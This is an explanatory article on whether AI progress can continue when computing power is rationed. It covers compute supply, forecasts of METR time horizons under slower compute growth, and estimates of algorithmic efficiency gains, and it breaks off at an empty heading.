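# Can AI progress continue when computing power is rationed?

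## What computing power does in AI, and the ways it can be rationed

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and making or using one requires multiplying and adding such numbers many trillions of times. The capacity to do this arithmetic is called "compute". It comes from AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and its successors, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, which perform huge quantities of simple operations at the same time. Developers install tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres and link them to work on one problem. AI has improved while the compute behind it has grown rapidly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the growth in compute used to train the most notable models at 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Researchers disagree about what would happen if developers could no longer get as much compute as they want.

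The supply of computing power cannot rise quickly to meet demand. TSMC, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips. Three firms make most of the high-speed memory these chips use, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that etch the finest circuits. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, chip output grows only as fast as the slowest part of this supply chain, which in late 2025 was probably memory. Data centres and their power supply also take time. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, takes about two years to build, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

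### Units of compute

Computing work is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Training runs get only a fraction of that, because chips sit idle while waiting for data and for each other. Ten thousand H100s working at 30% of their peak for a hundred days would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

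Stocks of chips need another unit, since a new chip may do the work of several old ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database uses the H100-equivalent, which is calculated by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Running a finished model also depends heavily on memory and on links between chips, so the capacity to run models can differ a good deal from what peak speeds suggest. In a November 2026 entry in *Data Insights*, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

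### Training, experiments and inference

Developers use compute for training, experiments and inference, largely on the same kinds of chip. Training produces the final model, in a run that can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Experiments are trial runs, mostly smaller, that test whether a research idea works before developers use it in a full run. Inference is running the finished model each time a person or program sends it a request. Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, says inference was long neglected. If ten times as many people use a model and each uses it ten times as heavily, the developer needs close to a hundred times the compute.

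The final training run takes a small part of an AI developer's research and development computing budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final runs of released models. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had just published their accounts. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. These are shares of spending. The final run's share of the operations performed is probably somewhat larger, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does.

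Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and inference for customers. If final training runs took the same share of research and development compute as in 2024, they used roughly a twentieth of the company's total. A developer in OpenAI's position could therefore protect its next big training run through quite a severe shortage if it was willing to cut experiments or turn customers away. Its choice between those two cuts would greatly affect what happens later.

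### Better methods and effective compute

A given capability also gets cheaper over time. Developers find better model designs, better training data and better training procedures, and reach with a smaller run what once took a larger one. Algorithmic progress is the name for this saving. To put methods and hardware on one scale, researchers speak of effective compute:

effective compute = A × C

where C is the training compute in FLOP and A is the efficiency of the methods relative to some starting year. Take a model that a developer trains this year with 10^25 FLOP, and set A at 1. Suppose that a year later better methods reach the same result with a third of the compute, so that A is 3, and that the developer also has five times as many operations to spend. Effective compute has then grown 15-fold, to 1.5 × 10^26. If a shortage had held C where it was, effective compute would still have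 tripled. The tripling of A is only for illustration, but the factor of five is the actual trend: Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable ones at a given date, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

A and C may not be independent, although they appear so in the formula. Some methods are scale-dependent improvements, whose savings grow with the size of the run, so limiting C also reduces their benefit. Researchers also find new methods partly by running experiments, which use compute. How far A would keep rising with C held down is the most contested question in the subject.

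### Stock and flow

The total stock of computing power is different from the amount added each year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million of them were already running. The total had tripled within the year, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new.

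If production stopped growing and factories delivered 13 million H100-equivalents every year, the stock would still rise by 65% in the first year. A flat budget would increase the stock faster than flat production because chips are improving, with performance per dollar up about 49% a year since 2023. The table compares both cases with one in which yearly additions keep growing 2.5-fold, without accounting for chips that wear out.

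| End of year | Additions stay flat | Spending stays flat | Additions grow 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 33 million | 39 million | 53 million |
| 2027 | 46 million | 68 million | 134 million |
| 2028 | 59 million | 111 million | 337 million |

If additions stay flat, the stock nearly triples in three years, whereas in 2025 it did so in one. Its annual growth rate falls from 65% to 39% to 28%, and eventually retirements match additions. If chips last five years, the stock levels off at five years' worth of additions, or 65 million. The flat-spending column is somewhat generous, because much of the 49% comes from one strong chip generation, Nvidia's Blackwell, and price-performance had barely changed before it.

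Epoch AI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Its analysts fitted that trend to quarterly sales, so it measures growth in the capacity added each quarter, not in the total. The two rates soon converge when growth is steady, but growth was uneven over this period. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found that quarterly additions had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, in the rush after ChatGPT, but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 2.5-fold figure is the better guide to the present. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect only a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

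### Four ways to share out too little

Rationing here means any way of allocating compute that leaves some who want it with less than they would use. The most familiar way is by price. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, though by late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that the market was turning. Sellers can also hold the price steady and limit the quantity with queues or usage caps. In March 2026, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Heim thinks AI companies have so far preferred caps to higher prices because caps let every customer have some of the product.

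Much rationing happens outside markets. Inside a large company, executives divide the chips among departments. At Google, about half of the compute for machine learning goes to the cloud business, and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind shares the rest with uses such as recommendation systems. Governments also ration chips by law, as the United States has done since October 2022 by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China.

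The method of rationing largely determines who gets less computing power. High prices exclude people with little money, while usage caps restrict the heaviest users. An executive who moves chips from research to serving customers slows the company's next model, perhaps without anyone outside noticing. Export controls restrict rich and poor companies alike in the targeted countries, except when companies smuggle chips or rent data centres abroad. Shortages of the same size can therefore affect AI progress quite differently.

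### Shrinking, slowing and falling behind demand

People use "compute shortage" to mean at least three things. One is that the amount of compute shrinks because chips are retired or switched off faster than new ones arrive. This has not happened worldwide. Two-thirds of the stock was less than a year old at the end of 2025, so a worldwide decline would require a near halt in production or a deliberate shutdown. A single company, however, can lose compute overnight if a lease ends or a government cuts off its access.

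In another case, compute keeps growing but more slowly than before. This has been happening worldwide since 2023. It could also happen to the leading developers, whose compute has lately grown faster than the world's. That was possible because they started with a small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably still used less than half of the total at the end of 2025. Their share cannot rise forever, and once it stops rising, their compute will grow only as fast as the world's.

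Computing power can also run short while its supply is growing fast, if demand grows faster. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Suppose supply and demand both start at 100, and a year later supply is 250 and demand is 500. Half of the demand goes unmet, prices rise, and customers complain of usage caps, but the world runs two and a half times as much AI as before.

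Evidence for one kind of rationing is poor evidence for another. The caps of spring 2026 suggest that demand exceeded supply, but training runs could still have been larger than ever. Likewise, a fall in rental prices may mean only that buyers have become more cautious. Excess demand can affect the pace of research through how companies allocate their own chips, since a developer that can't serve all its customers' demand has a reason to take chips from its experiments.

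### How fast, and for whom

Rationing raises two separate questions. The first is how fast the frontier advances when compute is short. Capability has no natural unit, but a common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need to do the work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically.

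Some expect progress to slow roughly in step with compute, because larger training runs have driven most of the gains and finding better methods also requires experiments that use a lot of compute. Others expect better methods to sustain progress, especially as AI systems take over more of the research. Which view is right depends largely on how easily research labour can replace experiments, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution.

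The other question is who reaches the frontier. Compute is already concentrated. According to the customs-based estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Some expect scarcity to leave the frontier to a few rich firms, which can outbid everyone else for chips and keep the best models to themselves. Others expect followers to reach the frontier too, some months later and at much lower cost, by copying published methods, building on open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), and training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation).

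How fast AI progresses is a separate question from who can keep up. If progress slows, the leaders become easier to catch. If better methods keep it going, a follower with few chips may gain by copying them, or may fall further behind because the methods that matter most help only in training runs too large for its chips.

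## The view that progress slows as compute growth slows

From 2019 to 2025, the length of the tasks that AI models could complete, known as their time horizon, grew at a steady exponential rate, and so did the compute of the companies that built them. People who expect a compute shortage to slow AI think the growth in compute caused most of the growth in ability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put this view into equations, tested part of it on published models and used it to make a forecast. Their main result is that if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

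### METR's time-horizon trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and uses the time they take as the length of each task. It then has an AI model attempt each task several times and fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. It reflects how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

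In METR's original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, which is a 3.3-fold increase each year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of three and a half minutes for the original GPT-4, from 2023, and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025.

### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues begin by assuming that the time horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of methods A:

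Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. For the improvement of methods they borrow an equation from economists' models of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, ∝ means "is proportional to", and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ determines how much extra experiments help. If λ is 1, doubling E doubles the speed of improvement. If λ is lower, doubling E has a smaller effect, perhaps because many of the added experiments duplicate one another. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as methods improve. The equation has no term for researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that a lab has more ideas than it can test, so experiments limit the speed of progress.

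Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, this fraction rises when A lags behind, which speeds up A's growth, and falls when A runs ahead, which slows it. In the long run, A grows at the rate that keeps the fraction constant, which is λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment has a half-life of months while compute grows as fast as it has, and somewhat longer in a slowdown.

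Effective compute grows at the rate of C plus the rate of A. If training and experiments keep their shares of a developer's research and development (R&D) compute, both rates are multiples of the growth rate of the total:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

The number γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. It could change as models get larger. But the horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute both rose along nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, and in this equation that can happen only if γ stays constant. F is then a power law, in which every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

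Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with unchanged methods makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. For λ/β they cite an earlier estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI. Together these give a multiplier of 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, which is two doublings, the horizon should double about 1.8 times a year, or once every 6.8 months. This is close to the seven months in METR's original data, although both estimates are rough.

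Suppose compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year. Compute then doubles once a year instead of twice, so the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks of one work month (about 167 hours) takes about 7.4 doublings, which is 52 months at the old pace and 103 at the new one. The table applies the same rule to other growth rates.

| Yearly growth of R&D compute | Horizon doubles every | From one hour to one work month |
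|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 7 months | 52 months |
| 3-fold | 9 months | 65 months |
| 2.5-fold | 11 months | 78 months |
| 2-fold | 14 months | 103 months |
| 1.5-fold | 24 months | 177 months |

The 2.5-fold row matters most for the near future, because a leading developer whose share of the world's chips stopped rising would end up near it.

Such a developer could move chips from experiments to its final training run, but under the equations this would produce only a one-time gain. Suppose training takes a tenth of R&D compute and the developer raises that to a fifth. Training compute doubles and experimental compute falls by a ninth. Using the estimates above, the horizon ends up about 30% longer than it would have been, equal to less than three months of progress at the old pace. After that, it grows at the same rate as it would have without the shift.

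### If compute stops growing

The long-run formula seems to imply that progress stops when compute stops growing, since any multiple of zero is zero. The equation for methods gives a milder answer. If a developer has a fixed stock of chips and runs the same quantity of experiments every year, E^λ is a constant, and A follows

A(t) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where A starts at 1, t is the number of years since the freeze and g is the growth rate of A at the moment of the freeze. After a while A grows roughly in proportion to t^(1/β), which is a power of time and not an exponential. Its growth rate, g / (1 + βgt), keeps falling but never reaches zero. Experiments still produce improvements, but each further percentage gain takes more experiments than the one before, and the developer can't run them any faster.

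If β = 1 and methods start out improving 3.5-fold a year, the rate that Whitfill and colleagues infer from METR's data, A then rises by the same amount each year, reaching 2.3 after one year, 3.5 after two and 13.7 after ten. If training compute is frozen too, the horizon becomes 3.3 times as long over those ten years, a gain that took one year at the old pace. The result depends on β, for which Whitfill and colleagues give no separate figure. With β = 0.5, which means that the difficulty of finding new ideas grows more slowly, ten years of frozen compute yield roughly 18 months of progress at the old pace.

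A complete freeze in compute is much more severe than anything in the chip market, where even flat production would keep the world's stock of chips growing. But a single company could face one, and so could all of them if governments capped the compute AI developers may use.

### A test on two families of models

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed AI models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Some developers release families of such models in several sizes, and the researchers chose Llama 3.1 from Meta and Qwen 2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. If F is a power law, plotting the horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family. The two lines should have the same slope, even though the companies used different methods.

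The 30 data points came fairly close to this. A single slope for both families explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after each combination of family and benchmark got its own starting level (an R² of 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text. The biggest model therefore had little data for its size, and some of its compute was wasted. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that a well-balanced training run would have needed for the same result, which raised the R² to 0.949.

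The test has several weaknesses, most of which Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only two model families. They inferred Qwen's horizons from its scores on other benchmarks, and they ran METR's tasks on Llama less carefully than METR usually does. The fit is also weak evidence that the line is straight, because the models span about four orders of magnitude in compute, and almost any steadily rising curve would produce a high R² over such a range. A curve that flattens towards the top fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Both families date from 2024, before developers put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed.

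If the curve does flatten, slower compute growth delays harder tasks by more, because each step up in ability requires a larger multiple of compute than the last. Evidence against the power law could therefore strengthen the pessimistic view.

### The forecast

Whitfill and colleagues based the compute path in their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information had published. They assumed that spending would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that, and that operations per dollar would keep improving as they had since 2018. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

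The equations then give 2033 as the year AI can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability, compared with 2029 if the old trend had continued. One-week tasks are delayed by about two years, and one-month tasks at 80% reliability by about seven. In the version with a flattening curve, even one-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years.

Harder tasks are delayed longer because more of the doublings they require come after the slowdown begins. If compute growth halves at the start of 2028, each later doubling of the horizon takes 14 months instead of seven, which adds seven months to the delay. Tasks that models can already do by then are not delayed. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon at any given time, so it has more doublings left to reach a given length when the slowdown starts, and the delay is longer. For the same reason, the forecast depends heavily on how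 far AI gets before compute growth slows.

### What drives the improvement in methods

Horizon and compute rising together can't show that compute was the cause, because many other things also grew exponentially at AI companies in those years. OpenAI's staff, for example, grew about 1.6-fold a year. If researchers alone had driven the improvement in methods, this steady growth in staff would have produced the same straight line. The claim that slower compute growth causes a proportional slowdown in progress comes from the assumption that experiments limit research.

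The test on Llama and Qwen removes only part of this problem. The models within each family use the same methods, so the test is fairly direct evidence that more training compute makes better models. But it provides no evidence on whether more experiments produce better methods faster. With λ/β at 0.95, about 51% of the growth in the horizon comes directly from larger training runs and 49% from better methods, so the test supports about half of the argument.

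If the other half is wrong, and methods keep improving at their old pace however few experiments a company runs, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about a quarter, not by half. The horizon would double every 9.4 months, and the climb from one hour to one work month would take about 70 months. That is much less than 103 months, but a year and a half longer than at the old rate of compute growth. Slower compute growth would therefore slow progress in either case, and the disagreement is over how much.

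Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers to the equation. They calculate that if staff keeps growing as before while compute growth halves, the horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The calculation leaves out AI systems doing research, which a company can copy as often as its chips allow, whereas its human staff grows fairly slowly. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly rule out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips.

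### The measurements of 2026

METR's measurements since the forecast show the horizon growing much faster than the old trend. When METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. That same month, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

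By May the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published a new set with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

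This is well ahead of even the forecast without a slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues' unslowed trend reaches one-month tasks in 2029. A work week is two doublings shorter than a work month, so at seven months per doubling, the trend reaches week-long tasks in late 2027 or 2028. At the current pace, models would go from a work week to a work month in about seven months, around the middle of 2027. The slowdown in OpenAI's projected compute does not begin until around 2028, so it would not delay one-month tasks at 50% reliability, and the 2033 date is probably years too late.

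The faster pace is a more serious problem for the claim that horizon and compute grow in proportion. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. For the equation to hold with its old constants, R&D compute at the leading companies would have had to grow ten- to fifteenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and additions to the world's compute have grown even more slowly. Either the measurements exaggerate the speed-up, or something besides the total amount of compute has been driving it.

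Measurement error probably explains only part of the gap. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes, whereas beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Models' time horizons rose through this range between 2023 and early 2025, so the trend in those years overstates their progress, and the power law can't hold exactly across the range. But the rise from one hour, METR's estimate for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in spring 2025, to a work week was entirely above 30 minutes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A larger worry is that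 most of the human times in METR's new set are estimates, because few people have spent a week or more on a test task.

Unlike most work, METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google and found that the companies' models reach 80% reliability only on much shorter tasks than METR's chart implies. Faisal gives Naam's figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart would predict. The old link between compute and progress may therefore have changed less on everyday research work than METR's tasks suggest.

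*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributes the speed-up in time horizons to developers raising the compute they spend on reinforcement learning from a very low level. That compute could grow much faster than total compute until it made up a sizeable share of spending. Growth in the horizon would then return to a slower pace, probably in 2026 or 2027. The effect should be strongest on tasks that a computer can score, because reinforcement learning works best on them, and this fits the gap between METR's tasks and office work. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, but the period covered by the prediction lasts until the end of 2027.

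Even a sudden jump at a single company can be hard to attribute to compute or to better methods. Around March 2026, OpenAI's models improved sharply in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then caught up all at once while also applying two years of accumulated research. If so, compute and methods improved together, and we can't tell from the size of the jump how much each contributed.

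The other explanation is that AI systems now do enough of the research to speed it up, which conflicts with the assumption that only experiments matter. METR examined Anthropic in November 2026 and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If METR is right, research labour belongs in the equation for methods, and compute growth alone does not determine how fast they improve. But the world's supply of AI compute was still growing quickly in 2026, so the estimate can't show how much AI researchers would achieve if the number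 of experiments they could run stopped growing.

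## The view that better methods keep progress going

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had in 2020. It does far better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates from such comparisons that the training compute needed for a given MMLU score fell by a factor of two to five each year. If such gains continue without more chips, a developer with a fixed amount of compute could keep improving its models for years.

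*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a precedent from another field of computing. In 2020, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They ran modern programs on computers from around 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better methods had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

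### Measuring better methods

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers pick a level of performance and compare how much training compute models needed to reach it at different dates. The simplest method is to draw a line through the models that reached that level with the least compute. Few models qualify, and the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply a fivefold saving every month, or about 240-million-fold in a year.

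Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used a statistical model instead. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicts the next word in standard texts. They began with a known formula for the prediction error L of a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and D tokens of training text:

L = L₀ + a/N^p + b/D^q

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues replaced N, the number of parameters, and D, the amount of training data, with effective values, N × e^(mt) and D × e^(nt), where t is the number of years since a starting date. A newer model then behaves as if it were larger and had more text to learn from. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so better methods raise effective compute at the rate m + n. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold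 reduction each year, which people usually round to three. Over the same period, growth in compute improved models even more than better methods did.

Predicting text is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. To separate methods from compute, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, much as Whitfill and colleagues did. Ten times the compute added about 0.39 units on average. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, and roughly 0.3 of that remained after subtracting the effect of their extra compute. Better methods therefore added as much capability each year as a sixfold increase in compute would have.

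Prices give another estimate. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Some of that fall came from companies cutting their profit margins, so the researchers repeated the calculation with only open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because anyone can offer them. After they also removed the fall in hardware prices, the remaining saving was about threefold a year. This saving is in running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training them.

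### Why the estimates differ

Anson Ho reviewed estimates of algorithmic progress for Epoch AI, and their error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a lower guess of about fourfold, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei made in 2025.

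The threefold estimate from 2024 covers only pretraining, not post-training, in which developers refine a model for particular tasks and teach it to reason step by step. According to Epoch AI, the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold saving on some science and mathematics tests. Estimates that include these models, which arrived in late 2024, are higher, but developers can't count on another improvement of that size every year.

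The results also depend on how much of the progress researchers credit to compute. Extra compute helped a good deal in the Llama 2 family, which implies that better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about four a year. It helped less in Llama 3.1, so the same progress at the frontier implies a factor of 20. Ho, Denain and colleagues do not know why the families differ. Parker Whitfill has criticised the 2024 estimate for treating all developers as equally skilled at any given date. Dropping that assumption could raise or lower the estimate, and might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

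Much of the measured saving may come from better data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so if efficiency rose tenfold a year, it would be about a million times as efficient. Anson Ho finds such a large gain hard to explain by changes in design, because the two models are not that different. He thinks better data accounts for most of such gains, citing an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on largely unsorted web pages. They now filter their data heavily and add material written by other models to teach particular skills. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data.

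Distillation can save an especially large amount of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT with about 3% of the training compute, but that 3% does not include the compute used to train BERT. The developer with the best model has no stronger model to learn from. A leader with frozen compute should therefore expect smaller gains than the highest estimates suggest, although it could still improve its data in other ways.

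### What a freeze in compute would cost

Suppose that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, close to its recent rate, and methods improve threefold. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold. If compute freezes and methods keep improving at the same rate, effective compute grows only threefold. Capability rises by roughly equal steps with each tenfold increase in effective compute, so the two cases should be compared by their logarithms:

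log 3 / log 13.5 = 0.42

Progress continues at 42% of its old rate, so what used to take 12 months takes 28. If methods improve tenfold a year, the rate is 60% of the old one (log 10 / log 45).

| Yearly gain from methods | Where the rate comes from | Growth of effective compute before the freeze | Share of growth left after it | Time to make a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 9-fold | 32% | 38 months |
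| 3-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 13.5-fold | 42% | 28 months |
| 6-fold | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 27-fold | 54% | 22 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 45-fold | 60% | 20 months |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 225-fold | 72% | 17 months |

The exact rate matters less than one might expect, because a freeze slows progress by a factor of 1.4 to 3.2 for any rate between twofold and fiftyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better methods, or 40% and 52% with other data. The share is similar on the capability scale, at 54% (0.3 of 0.55 units), but that estimate is uncertain enough that the true share could be anything from about a fifth to nine tenths.

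All these figures assume that methods keep improving at the same rate after compute stops growing. Whitfill and colleagues' equation, in which experiments limit research, gives much slower progress in the long run. With β = 1, methods that had been improving 3.5-fold a year would become only 13.7 times as efficient over ten years of frozen compute, compared with about 276,000 times at an unchanged rate. After one year the gap is small, 2.3-fold against 3.5-fold, so a one-year shortage would be weak evidence for either view.

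### Getting more from a fixed supply

A developer with rationed computing power can also shift some of it from experiments to final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, or $0.5 billion, went to final runs. Most of the remainder went to experiments. If OpenAI had moved half of that remainder to final runs, those runs could have been 5.5 times as large, which equals more than a year of normal growth. But OpenAI could do this only once, and with half as many experiments it would probably find better methods more slowly.

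OpenAI has already made a better model with a smaller final training run. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI explains that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the capability scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a difference of about a year's progress at the frontier. But OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute nearly doubled in 2025, to about $9 billion, so this was not progress on fixed compute. Much of that money could have paid for the experiments behind GPT-5.

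Developers can save inference compute by training smaller models on more text than usual. Such a model can match a larger one, though it needs more compute to train. Tadepalli cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting inference compute tenfold takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. A company that uses half of its compute for inference and a twentieth for final training runs, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025, would free 25% of its compute by halving inference. The longer training runs would use an additional 5% to 15%, leaving a net saving of 10% to 20%.

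The opposite trade is to let an existing model reason for longer before it answers. The model does better on hard problems without further training, but uses more inference compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. When they held the cost fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, improved only about half as fast. The difference was much smaller for mathematics and programming. If inference compute is scarce, longer reasoning for some users leaves less for everyone else. Longer reasoning makes most sense where a few good answers are very valuable, as they may be in the developer's own research.

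Newer chips help under some kinds of rationing. A developer with a fixed budget or electricity supply can replace old chips with ones that perform more operations per dollar or per watt. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run improvement in compute per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year. If methods also improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year on a flat budget, and 58% of the old growth would remain. A legal cap on operations would rule out this gain, and export controls can keep a country from buying the newest chips.

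### A forecast from 2022

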